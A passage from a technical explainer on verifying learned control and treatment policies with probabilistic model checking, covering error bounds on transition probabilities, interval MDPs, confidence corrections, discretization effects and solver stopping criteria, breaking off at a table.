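| Random | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Doctors' estimated policy | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Best policy | 0.88 | 0.96 |

With the lower threshold, the best policy would cut deaths to 4%, compared with 23% among the real patients. Choudhary and colleagues call this survival rate unreasonably high and suspect that the policy exploits rare actions that happened to turn out well. To test this, they removed actions at random and recomputed survival, 32 times for each setting. The results varied more in the model with the lower threshold, which is consistent with its best policy relying on a few such actions.

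The test cannot separate luck from real benefit. A policy that relied on a few rare but effective treatments would show the same pattern, and a wider choice of actions tends to raise the maximum anyway. Outcomes from patients whose data were not used to build the model could separate the two, but Choudhary and colleagues did not make that comparison because a benchmark serves as its own ground truth. At a threshold of 20, the bias should be smaller because four times as many cases halve the typical sampling error, but nobody has measured how much of the gap between 0.78 and 0.875 the bias explains.

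The usual remedy is to split the data. An engineer can train the policy on a model built from half of the patients, then check it on a second model built from the other half. In the toy example, 20 new patients on the chosen treatment would give an estimate that averages 0.2 again, because their outcomes did not influence the choice. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the same principle without a second model. It withholds the test outcomes from the optimizer, then reweights them to estimate what would have happened under the new policy.

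Splitting the sepsis records in half would reduce the average number of blocks for each combination of state and action from about 13 to six or seven. Engineers can reduce this loss of data by dividing the records into several parts and, for each part, training a new policy on all the others. But as *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) explains, this measures the value of the learning procedure, which can differ from the value of the policy they intend to deploy.

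A policy can also exploit errors in a hand-built model. The platelet policy, too, was trained in the model later used to evaluate it, although seven demand averages offer fewer favorable errors to exploit than thousands of separate estimates. The bridge study, *COOL-MC*, found signs that its policy exploits the model's artificial 20-year limit, after which failures are not counted. When Gross altered the network's input so that it always indicated one of the last four years, the failure probability rose from 3.5% to 7.5%, which suggests that the policy neglects maintenance near the end of the 20 years.

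### A weakness that the survival probability could not show

Gross used two methods to find that the sepsis policy depends mainly on the previous fluid dose. The first shuffles the values of one input among the states and records how often the chosen action changes. It ranked the previous fluid dose first in 93.4% of states. The second disconnects one input from the network and recomputes survival. Disconnecting the previous fluid dose lowered survival more than disconnecting any other input. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose, largely regardless of how the patient's organs are doing.

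The survival probability was still the best possible because the network receives only the cluster centres as inputs when the chain is built. If the previous dose is enough to tell the clusters apart, a network can use it to choose the right action for each one. Another network might choose the same actions using blood pressure and organ function. Both would induce the same Markov chain, so Storm would return 0.8751 for both.

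The two networks would behave differently on patients whose previous dose is unusual for their condition, such as those in a hospital that gives less fluid to equally sick people. The first network might then mistake a very sick patient for a mild case. The model contains no such patients because each cluster pairs one dose with one condition.

The importance ranking identifies a specific assumption to test on patients from another hospital or a later period. It does not prove that the policy would harm anyone. The previous dose carries information about how sick the doctors thought the patient was, and a sensible doctor would take it into account.

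### When a neural network predicts the next state

Some environment models are neural networks, often called world models, trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. The origin of their probabilities is harder to trace. In ICU-Sepsis, an analyst with access to the records can find out that 20 patients received a certain dose and compute an interval from that count. A neural network has no such count for each prediction. It also produces probabilities for doses that no patient ever received, and its output may not distinguish these from the probabilities for common doses.

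*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* warns that even when a model is highly accurate on its training data, optimization can systematically exploit its errors and produce a policy whose predicted value is far above its true value. For example, a world model might be right about nearly every situation in the data but wrong about a few unusual actions. If the errors make those actions look safe, training will steer the policy towards them, and the policy will visit the badly predicted situations much more often than they appear in the data.

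Storm also cannot work on such a network directly. Someone first has to turn its predictions into a finite table, for instance by evaluating the network at a grid of states. The probability Storm computes is exact for that table, but the table approximates the network, which in turn approximates the data.

Engineers can recover part of the missing information by training several networks on different samples of the data and comparing their predictions. Where the networks disagree, the data probably offer little support for any of the predictions. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data support a prediction, because networks with the same design and the same gaps in their data can make the same mistake.

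## Working out how far errors in the transition probabilities move the result

The transition tables built from seven demand averages and from 17,000 patient records both contain errors. Each row of a table lists the probabilities of all next states, given the current state and the action the policy takes there. A run uses the table at every step, so small errors can build up into a large error in the final probability. The size of that error depends on how wrong each row is.

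### Running the model and the real system side by side

The total variation distance between two rows is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of next states. If the model assigns probability 0.2 to harm following the middle state of the toy example and the true probability is 0.3, the distance is 0.1. For longer rows, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries. The overlap between the rows is the sum of the smaller of the two entries for each next state, and it equals 1 minus the distance.

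We assume that the real system has the same states as the model and that every row of the model's transition probabilities is within distance e of the true row. We then imagine running the two side by side under the same policy, from the same starting state, with the random draws paired so that they agree as often as possible.

1. While the two runs are in the same state, their rows overlap by at least 1 − e. With at least that probability, both move to the same next state.
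2. Otherwise they separate, and the argument assumes nothing about what either does afterwards.
3. The probability that they are still together after T steps is therefore at least (1 − e)ᵀ.
4. If they stay together for all T steps, a collision within that time occurs in both runs or in neither.

The two probabilities of a collision can differ only through runs that separate, so

|true probability − model probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ ≤ T × e.

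Mathematicians call this pairing a coupling. It doesn't alter either system, because each run, taken alone, still follows its own table. The bound holds for any event determined by the first T steps.

With e = 0.001 and T = 200, the bound is 0.18. The platelet policy's computed stockout risk is 2.9%, so its true risk could be anywhere from 0 to 21%. Yet an observer who watched one whole run and guessed whether it came from the model or the real system would be right at most 59% of the time.

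Half of the 200 steps in the platelet model are orders, which involve no chance. If the model represents them correctly, errors can enter only at the 100 demand steps, and the bound falls to 0.095. But 0.001 is a very small error for a demand forecast. If Wednesday's average demand were 8.08 units instead of 8, an error of 1%, the distance between the two Poisson distributions would already be about 0.011. With an error of that size on every day of the week, the bound would be 0.67.

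### Where the bound comes from

The result goes back to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The lemma states that a policy earns nearly the same total reward in an estimated model as in the true one if every estimated probability is close enough to the true value. Kearns and Singh needed it to show that a program can learn a good policy for an unknown MDP from a manageable amount of experience.

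Later proofs compared whole rows but added a fresh error at every step, as if the two systems could separate again after they had already separated. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, tracked the overlap instead, which gives the factor (1 − e)ᵀ. With e = 0.001 and T = 2,000, adding errors gives a meaningless 2, while the overlap gives 0.86. (Their error figure is the full sum of absolute differences, twice the total variation distance, so anyone who moves a number from one paper's formula to another's should check which distance it uses.)

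*Robust PCTL Model Checking* (D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen, 2012) examines when a property that holds in an approximate chain also holds in the original. Its result covers robust formulas, whose truth does not change when the probability thresholds are tightened or relaxed by a certain margin. In the toy example, the policy fails with probability 0.14 and the requirement allows 0.15, so the margin is 0.01. A run takes at most two steps, so the requirement still holds under any row errors up to 0.005.

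Their own numerical bound grows quickly with the number of steps. For a model of the dice game craps and an error of 0.001, it exceeds 1 at the fifth step. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context*, proved the sharper bound 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ under a stricter definition of closeness, which two chains with the same states and nearly equal rows satisfy. They also showed that the 2012 definition is too weak for such a bound, because two states can be arbitrarily close by that definition even when one is certain to reach a target within two steps and the other never reaches it.

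No bound that uses only the per-step error e and the number of steps T can be tighter than 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ. Bian and Abate prove this with one system that never fails and another that moves to a failure state with probability e at each step. After T steps, their failure probabilities differ by exactly that amount. This case is realistic, since the first system could be a model whose builder overlooked a hazard. If the hazard causes failure with probability 0.001 per step, the model gives a failure probability of 0 over 200 steps, while the true probability is 18%.

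### Why the true error is often much smaller

In the toy example, changing the 0.2 to 0.3 raises the failure probability from 0.14 to 0.21. The bound for e = 0.1 and two steps is 0.19, almost three times the actual change of 0.07. It allows for an error of 0.1 in every row, although the start row is correct, and it doesn't account for the 30% of runs that never reach the middle state.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that uses the average distance over the states and actions the policy visits in the model, instead of the largest distance anywhere. This version applies to discounted rewards, but the same idea works for a run of T steps if we sum each row's distance times the expected number of visits to that row. In the toy example, this gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which is the exact change.

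Even this version assumes that every error pushes runs towards failure. In a table estimated from data, some errors raise the failure probability and others lower it, so they partly cancel. Suppose each row has 50 equally likely next states and is estimated from 500 observations. The typical distance from the true row is then about 0.13, and the general bound over ten steps is 0.75. Few people would believe that such a table is that uninformative about the overall risk, but proving otherwise requires more information than e and T.

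### Changing one probability at a time

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result depends on each entry. Let x(s) again be the probability of failure from state s. If someone moves a small amount of probability in the row for state s from next state s′ to next state s″, then

change in failure probability ≈ (expected visits to s) × (x(s″) − x(s′)) × (amount moved).

Moving 0.1 from "safe" to "unsafe" in the middle state raises the probability of reaching "unsafe" by 0.7 × (1 − 0) × 0.1 = 0.07. Moving 0.1 from "safe" to "middle" in the start state raises it by only 1 × (0.2 − 0) × 0.1 = 0.02. An engineer who can fund one more round of tests should therefore test the middle state.

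The formula assumes the rest of the table is correct. If both errors are present, the failure probability is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, slightly more than the 0.23 from adding the separate changes to 0.14. With hundreds of errors in the same direction, the gap can be much wider. For MDPs, where some choices remain open, *Dealing with Uncertainty in Verification of Nondeterministic Systems* (Serrano Llerena, 2017) proposes a method based on the same kind of perturbation analysis.

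For a hand-built model, it is simpler to change the inputs and run the check again. An analyst could raise the average platelet demand for each day of the week by 5% in turn, and then raise all seven together, because growing demand would probably affect every day. Those eight runs would be far more informative about the 2.9% than the general bound is, but they would not test the assumption that demand follows a Poisson distribution.

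### Tiny errors in very long runs

Without a time limit, T is infinite and the general bound is 1, so it rules out nothing. The danger is real. Consider a system that at each step moves to the unsafe state with probability 0.000001, moves to safety with probability 0.000099, and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually fails with probability

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.000099) = 0.01.

If the true value of the first number is 0.000003, the failure probability is 0.000003 / 0.000102, or about 0.029. An error of two in a million nearly triples the risk. The sensitivity formula shows that the effect is this large because the system spends about 10,000 steps in its starting state, and the error applies at each of them.

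It is hard to tell from data which value is right. In a million observed steps, the expected number of failures is one at the lower rate and three at the higher. Even at the higher rate, there is a 5% chance of seeing none.

The problem is worse when nobody knows whether a transition is possible at all. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none, and no finite series of tails can tell these cases apart. A guarantee without a time limit therefore needs outside knowledge, either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*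 (2019) calls the minimum a relatively weak assumption in many realistic settings, such as chemical reactions with known bounds on their rates. It is a stronger assumption for rare accidents. If the system has a natural service life, using that as a time limit avoids the problem.

### Intervals in place of single probabilities

The usual remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model. An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability instead of one value, and the model checker computes the worst result that any transition probabilities within those ranges can produce. Storm and PRISM can both do this.

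Suppose the toy model's numbers came from experiments. Of 100 runs from the start state, 70 went to the middle state, and of 100 visits to the middle state, 20 ended in harm. Clopper–Pearson intervals at 97.5% confidence for each state give the first line below. The second line keeps the same proportions but uses 10,000 observations per state.

| Observations per state | Start to middle | Middle to unsafe | Worst-case failure |
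|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.586 to 0.799 | 0.118 to 0.305 | 0.244 |
| 10,000 | 0.690 to 0.710 | 0.191 to 0.209 | 0.149 |

The point estimate is 0.14 with either 100 or 10,000 observations per state, but only the larger sample shows that the policy meets the limit of 0.15, though by a narrow margin.

When a row has many next states, the checker finds the worst case by first giving each one the lower end of its range. The row must add up to 1, so the checker then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to the upper end of each range. For example, suppose three next states have failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and ranges of 0.1–0.3, 0.2–0.5 and 0.3–0.6. The lower ends add up to 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, the most dangerous state gets 0.2, which fills its range, and the next one gets the other 0.2. The worst row is therefore 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives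 a failure probability of 0.5 from this state. The checker repeats this calculation for all states, with updated failure probabilities, until the values settle.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an interval MDP for a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects an obstacle. Its definition requires each probability range either to be exactly zero or to exclude zero, because the checking algorithms need a fixed set of possible transitions. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance which transitions can happen. If the analyst builds ranges only for transitions that appear in the data, every unseen transition gets a probability of exactly zero, and the worst case will not include it.

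Intervals computed from data also cover only sampling error, not missing records or later changes in treatment. The bridge study's probabilities are invented, so there are no data to compute intervals from. An engineer could still choose a range for each probability and report the worst case, but the result would have no confidence level.

### Covering every row at once

The worst case is a valid bound only if all the ranges contain their true values. On average, about five of a hundred separate 95% intervals would miss. The standard correction uses the union bound, by which the chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual chances. To keep the total at or below α with n intervals, each may miss with probability at most α/n. This correction works whether or not the errors are related, and the toy example applied it by using 97.5% for each of two states to get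 95% overall.

The correction makes the intervals much wider when the model is large. The full sepsis model has 112,821 transitions, so for an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have only a one in 2.3 million chance of missing the true probability. If none of 20 patients died after some treatment, the correction would raise the upper limit on the risk of death from 17% to 53.5%.

The intervals need to cover the whole table at once, not just the 35,045 transitions that the trained policy uses, because Gross derived that policy from the same table and its rows may be the ones with the most favorable errors. The bound then holds for every policy in the model, however someone chose it. An analyst who has split the data can instead restrict the correction to the policy's own rows in the second table.

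This step is easy to get wrong. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) study a simulated car that must climb a hill while a neural network estimates its position from images. They divide the car's positions and speeds into 1,073 cells, with 11 possible sizes of estimation error in each. Their printed algorithm divides α by 11, which is enough to cover one cell. It would have to divide α by 11 × 1,073 to cover all the cells together.

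An analyst can get a tighter bound on the result by using Clopper–Pearson intervals, as *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) does, instead of the typically wider ones from Hoeffding's inequality (for a single probability, the same as Okamoto's bound). With no deaths among 20 patients, the 95% upper limit is 17% with Clopper–Pearson and 30% with Hoeffding. The bound can be tightened more when many rows share a parameter. The platelet model needs only seven intervals, for the demand averages, provided the demand formula is right. The analyst then has to search those seven ranges for the worst result.

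### A probability inside a confidence level

Such an analysis gives a confidence level and a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe. Peper and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − α, this probability is at least 1 − β. In the toy example with 100 observations per state, α is 0.05 and β is 0.244.

β limits how often the system fails. It describes chance in the system itself, which Kueffner and colleagues call aleatory uncertainty. α limits how often the whole procedure, from collecting the data to computing the bound, would produce a false bound. It comes from limited knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce α, or bring β closer to the true failure probability, but no amount of data will reduce the failure probability itself.

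Multiplying the two figures into one hides important differences. For example, a report for one fleet of delivery robots could have α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, and a report for another could have α = 0.01 and β = 0.05. In both cases (1 − α)(1 − β) is about 0.94. But if the first report's bound is true, at most 10 of every 1,000 trips fail on average, while if the second's is true, the limit is 50. All the robots in the first fleet depend on the same table, so if its bound is false, the failure rate could be too high on every trip, not just on 5% of them.

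With a fixed set of data, demanding more confidence widens the intervals and raises β. An analyst should therefore choose α before seeing the results.

### Collecting more data until the bound is good enough

Engineers who can run the system or a simulator on demand often work in rounds, collecting data, computing the intervals, checking the model and, if the bound is too loose, collecting more data. Kueffner and colleagues found that most existing methods for learned MDPs do this incorrectly, because they use the full allowance α again in every round. Each interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but the procedure stops when the result looks good, so every extra round adds another chance of a misleading interval. The researchers compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right", and conclude that the error invalidates the correctness proofs of six earlier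 papers. They name one earlier method that avoids the problem by dividing the allowance among all the rounds, which makes the intervals wider.

Their solution uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at every sample size simultaneously, so an engineer can check the result after each observation and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. One of their methods also avoids estimating each transition probability separately. The equation for a state uses its transition probabilities only to compute the average of x over the next states, so the method tests possible values of that average directly. On average, their tool needed 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

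The experiments assume that the set of possible transitions is known and that new samples are available on request. A blood bank with a simulator could meet both assumptions. The sepsis records are fixed, so a stopping rule can't add information to them. The analyst has to rely on tighter intervals, shared parameters or a simpler model with fewer rows to estimate.

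## Checking what discretization and numerical computation did to the number

The bounds on errors in transition probabilities assume that the real system has the same states as the model. But a car's speed or a patient's blood pressure can take any value in a range, and a model checker needs a finite list of states. Engineers therefore divide each range into bins and treat all the values in a bin as one state. This can change the failure probability even if every entry in the transition table is an exact average. The solver can add its own error, because it stops after a limited number of iterations and rounds its results.

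### How a bin can hide the risk

Suppose one bin covers a range of distances between a robot and a wall. The robot crashes with probability 0.2 at each step in the half nearer the wall and never crashes in the farther half. An engineer collects data evenly across the bin and correctly estimates an average risk of 0.1 per step. The robot spends five steps in this bin.

| | Probability of surviving five steps |
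|---|---|
| Averaged model | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 |
| Robot always in the near half | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 |
| Robot always in the far half | 1 |
| Half the robots always near, half always far | 0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.66 |

The averaged model is right if the robot lands in a random half at every step, regardless of where it was before. In the other cases the bin lacks the *Markov property*, which requires that the next step depend only on the current state and action. When half the robots stay near the wall, one in ten of all the robots crashes at the first step. The survivors are then more likely to be in the far half, and by the fifth step their risk is only 0.058, but the model still uses 0.1.

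More data would not fix this, because a confidence interval for the average risk covers sampling error but not the variation in risk inside the bin. With a million observations, the 95% interval would run from about 0.0994 to 0.1006. An interval MDP with that range would give a worst-case survival probability of 0.589, but a robot that stays close to the wall survives with probability 0.33.

The average also depends on the policy that produced the data. If a new policy drives closer to the wall, the true average risk in the bin rises, although the physics is the same. Training on the averaged model can easily produce such a policy, because the model assigns the same risk to the near and far halves of the bin.

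The overall failure rate is a poor test for this problem. If an engineer estimates a chain from complete runs of one policy, counts every transition and starts the chain from the same mix of states, the chain visits each bin exactly as often, on average, as the recorded runs did. It therefore also ends in failure exactly as often, whether or not the bins have the Markov property. So the close match between the sepsis model's survival rate under the doctors' estimated policy and the real survival rate is weak evidence that the clusters of patients are good.

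An engineer can learn more by comparing failure rates within a single bin, either between the first step there and the step after several steps there, or between runs that entered from different neighbouring bins. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the history matters and the bin needs splitting.

### Taking the worst case in each bin

An averaged abstraction can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, and you can't tell which from the computed probability. A conservative abstraction allows every behaviour that any point in a bin could produce. For the robot, this means treating it as if it were in the near half of its bin at every step, which gives a lower bound of 0.33 on the survival probability. That bound holds for every row of the table, though it is very pessimistic for a robot that never approaches the wall.

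*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced MOSAIC, an early tool of this type for neural-network policies. It assumes that the engineer knows the probability of each hardware fault and the system's equations of motion, which contain no randomness.

1. Cover the possible starting states with boxes, such as a range of angles combined with a range of speeds.
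2. Split each box into pieces on which the network always picks the same action. To do this, MOSAIC adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks a given action and positive elsewhere. It computes upper and lower bounds on this output over the whole piece, and halves the piece if the bounds have different signs.
3. Apply the equations to each piece, using arithmetic on whole intervals, to get a new box that contains every possible next state.
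4. Leave the choice of piece open, which makes the result an MDP, and label a box as failed if any point in it is a failure.
5. Compute the maximum probability of failure within k steps.

Bacci and Parker prove that this maximum is at least as high as the true failure probability from any point in the starting box. If the bound is too high to be useful, the tool splits the starting boxes and repeats the analysis.

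MOSAIC was tested on two standard balancing tasks in which each action had a 0.2 chance of executing twice. For a pendulum, just seven time steps required about 160,000 abstract states, or 225,000 after refinement, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The bound accounts for all the imprecision from grouping states into boxes, but not for a wrong equation or fault rate in the model.

In 2022 Bacci and Parker extended the approach to policies that sample their actions. An action's probability can then differ between states in the same box, so the method computes a range for it and produces an interval MDP. It also allows regions of states that aren't rectangular.

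The shape can greatly change the bound. In one task, a paddle must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangles, the upper bound on the failure probability was 0.63. With octagons it was 0, which proves that the policy never fails at this task in that model. The entire 0.63 therefore came from the abstraction, because the rectangles had merged safe and unsafe situations. When the tool no longer merged rectangles that lay inside earlier ones, the bound fell to 0.006, but the run took 91 minutes instead of 30.

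In the car-following task, the upper bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape, the merging and how finely the method split the boxes. All are valid, so the lowest is the one to use. A bound of 0.62 may only reflect boxes that are too coarse, so it does not show that the car is dangerous.

### Abstractions that a neural network learns

MOSAIC needs equations, but when nobody has them, a neural network can learn how to group the states. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) train a network to assign each real state to one of finitely many *latent* states. They also learn a table of transitions between the latent states and a simplified policy that chooses actions from the latent state alone. A model checker can then analyse this small model.

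To measure how much the grouping distorts behaviour, they use a distance based on bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they earn the same rewards and lead, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. The distance is zero for bisimilar states and grows as their behaviour differs. On average over the states that the policy visits, the distance between a real state and its latent state is at most

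(L_R + γ L_P) / (1 − γ).

L_R is the average one-step error in the reward, and L_P is the average one-step error in the next latent state. Because each covers only a single step, engineers can estimate both by running the system, without knowing its equations. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later events count for less.

The guarantee covers the simplified policy, not the original network, so the simplified policy is the one to deploy. The bound is also an average over visited states. For two particular states that share a latent state, the bound grows as either becomes rarer, which limits a safety claim because accidents often begin in rare states.

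Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, train the policy directly on the latent states and combine several such policies to cross a map of rooms. In their paper, L_P is the average total variation distance between the real probabilities of the next latent state and those in the model. L_P compares each real state with its bin, so it would show the problem with the robot. The risk in each half of the robot's bin differs from the bin's average by 0.1, so L_P = 0.1. If that error applies at every step, the coupling bound for five steps is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. The robot that always stays in the far half reaches this bound exactly, because it survives with probability 1 and the model gives 0.59.

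The 2025 paper bounds the average gap between the model's value and the real one by γL_P/(1 − γ). With the paper's γ of 0.99, this is 99 times L_P. The estimates of L_P ranged from 0.32 to 0.78, which gives bounds between 32 and 77 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, L_P would have to be at most about 0.0005.

The estimates probably overstate the error. Each estimate is 1 minus the average probability the model gave to the next latent state that actually occurred. If the next state depends on a fair coin and the model is perfect, that average is 0.5, so the estimated error is 0.5 although the true error is 0. The estimate is a valid upper limit on L_P, but it cannot approach zero in a system with much randomness.

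Comparing the model directly with simulated runs was more informative than the theoretical bound. For an agent in a map of the video game Doom with eight adversaries, the model gave a value of 0.242 and the runs gave 0.234. In a grid of nine rooms, where the agent had three life points, the model gave 0.434 and the runs gave 0.010. Both differences were within the bound.

These values discount each success by a factor of 0.99 per step, so they are lower than the probability of success. The Doom agent reached its goal in 89% of runs, but a success after 100 steps counts as only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. Discounting failures in the same way would make a policy look safer than it is, so a safety report should use the undiscounted probability.

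### Emergency braking with a camera

Vision systems combine both difficulties. The motion of a car follows simple equations, but no equation describes when a neural network will recognise an obstacle in a camera image. Cleaveland and colleagues model the two parts separately. In their example, a car drives towards a stationary obstacle and must stop more than 5 metres away. At each time step, if the detector reports the obstacle, the controller chooses no, light or full braking based on the distance and speed. If the detector misses the obstacle, the car does not brake.

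The paper models the car's motion with a conservative abstraction that leaves some choices open. It models the detector in three steps, using images collected at known distances.

1. Divide the distance into bins.
2. In each bin, count the detections and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability, with the union-bound correction for the number of bins.
3. Fit a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped curve, to all the data. Find how much the curve changes across each bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends.

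The third step deals with the variation that averages hide. In their synthetic test, the detection probability at a distance of x metres is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

The true probability is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40. With unlimited data spread evenly over a bin from 30 to 40 metres, the Clopper–Pearson interval would shrink to 0.5, which is wrong for a car at either end. The curve changes by 0.245 across the bin, so the widened interval runs from 0.255 to 0.745 and contains the true probability at every distance in the bin. It is wider than necessary here because it must also cover cases where the average lies close to one end of the true range.

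Smaller bins need less widening, but each contains fewer images, so its Clopper–Pearson interval is wider. Smaller bins also give the model checker more states to handle.

The researchers tested the method with the synthetic detector and with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. For CARLA they collected 181,000 images from 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. It crashed 330 times, so it is clearly unsafe, and the 95% interval for its collision probability is 0.62 to 0.70. The researchers wanted to know whether the computed ranges would contain the true probability.

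| How the model represents the detector | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals with widening | Contained it at every bin width | Contained it at every bin width |
| Intervals without widening | Only for very small bins | Only for small bins |
| One estimate per bin | Similar, with narrower ranges | Never |
| The logistic curve's own confidence intervals | Almost the same as using the true curve | Missed it for small bins |

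An earlier method from the literature, which used one estimate per bin, still produced a range of safety probabilities because the model of the car's motion leaves some choices open. In CARLA, that range did not contain the true probability at any bin width. With the synthetic detector, Cleaveland and colleagues also tried scaling down the widening. At 70% of the full amount, the range still contained the observed safety probability, so the full amount can be more than a particular system needs. The ranges were quite wide for large bins.

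The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes across each bin at least as much as the true detection probability does, which nobody has proved. The paper states that this assumption was "largely upheld" in the case studies and leaves the theory for future work. The assumption is easiest to defend if the true probability follows a logistic curve. It does so by construction in the synthetic test, but the failure of the fitted curve's own confidence intervals in CARLA suggests that it does not do so there.

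Suppose a detector works well at 30 and 34 metres but often misses the obstacle around 32 metres because of the number of pixels it covers there. A logistic curve only rises or only falls, so it can't reproduce this dip, and the widening could be too small. An engineer can look for dips by collecting extra images within a few bins and estimating the probability in much narrower slices. This check could refute the premise but not prove it.

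The Clopper–Pearson intervals also assume independent trials. Each CARLA run contributed about 360 images, and neighbouring images from the same run look very similar, so the intervals are probably narrower than the data justify. Keeping one image per run in each bin would be safer but would make the intervals much wider.

### How fine to make the tiles

The guaranteed probability can depend more on the size of the bins than on the system. Peper and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent on a square 12 units wide. The agent must come within 2 units of a waypoint in at most 100 steps without hitting barricades along two sides. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's. They divided the square into bins and computed a lower bound on the probability of success for each of four bin sizes, keeping the confidence setting α at 0.05.

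| Tile width | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 |

The task was the same each time. The 0.036 in the first row is a lower bound, so it doesn't show that the agent nearly always fails. The last row shows how far below the true value such a bound can be.

One likely cause is the size of the tiles, because the abstraction doesn't record where the agent is within a tile. The agent moves at most 0.7 units per step, so after one step it may still be in the same 1-unit-wide tile. In the worst case, the checker can repeatedly place it back at the near edge until the 100 steps run out.

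These four figures can be compared only with each other. The paper's main results for the same task, also with tiles 0.5 wide and α at 0.05, give guarantees between 0.69 and 0.84 for ten starting points. The tile-size test must have used a different setting, which the paper does not identify.

The bound rose tenfold between widths of 0.8 and 0.75, so a single tile size gives little idea of how much a finer grid would help. Engineers can halve the tile width until the bound stops improving or the computation becomes too large. Each halving produces four times as many tiles in two dimensions and sixteen times as many in four. With a fixed amount of data, each tile also gets a quarter or a sixteenth of the observations, and the wider intervals can cancel the gain. Engineers can keep the stated confidence by choosing the tile size on separate data or dividing α among all the sizes they try.

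By contrast, if the probability computed from an averaged abstraction changes as the bins shrink, the coarser bins were distorting it. If it stays the same, that is reassuring but does not bound the remaining error.

The worst case computed from a conservative abstraction is a valid bound only if the code that builds the abstraction includes every move the real system can make. The algorithm that Peper and colleagues print works out where a tile can lead by applying the policy and the equations to the tile's corners. If a neural network pushes a car right at every corner of a tile but left somewhere in the middle, the abstraction can miss a real move. MOSAIC avoids this problem by first splitting each box until the network's action is the same throughout. Peper and colleagues report that their abstraction covered 100% of the real trajectories they examined, which is good evidence for those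 runs but does not prove that it covers every possible trajectory.

### When the solver stops too early

Once the finite model is built, the tool has to solve its equations, usually by *value iteration* if the model is large. This method assigns 1 to the unsafe state and 0 to every other state, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average value of its next states. After k rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching the unsafe state from it within k steps.

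If the property has a time limit of 200 steps, the tool runs 200 rounds and stops, with no error apart from rounding. If the property has no time limit, the tool needs a test for when the values are close enough to their final level. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, explains that for roughly a decade, tools stopped when the change from one round to the next fell below a threshold. The remaining error can still be large when that change is small.

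Consider a system that moves to the unsafe state with probability 0.0000005 at each step, to the safe state with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the failure probability is 0.5. After k rounds, value iteration gives

0.5 × (1 − 0.999999ᵏ).

If the tool stops when the relative change falls below 0.000001, it runs for about 693,000 rounds and returns about 0.25. If it uses the absolute change instead, it stops after the first round, because the value has risen by only 0.0000005. It returns that value as the failure probability, which is a millionth of the correct answer.

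Value iteration approaches the exact probability from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Underestimating the probability of a crash makes the system look too safe, while underestimating the probability of reaching a goal safely errs on the side of caution.

The remaining error is roughly the last change multiplied by the expected number of remaining steps. In the example, the last change is 0.00000025 and the system runs for another million steps on average, which gives the missing 0.25. In the sepsis model, stays last about nine steps on average under the doctors' estimated policy. If stays under the trained policy are about as long, stopping at a change of 0.000001 would leave an error of about 0.00001, too small to matter for a survival probability of 0.8751. The risk of stopping too early is greatest in models with tiny time steps and rare outcomes, which are common in safety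 work.

Checking the result with a second tool may not reveal the problem, because two tools that use the same stopping rule can share the same error. In an example from *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 at a precision of 0.000001, but neither result came with a guarantee.

### Closing in from both sides

*Interval iteration* solves the stopping problem by computing a second set of values that starts at 1, while the first set starts at 0 as before. Both use the same averaging step, and the true probability always lies between them, so the tool stops when the gap is small enough.

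| Rounds | Lower value | Upper value |
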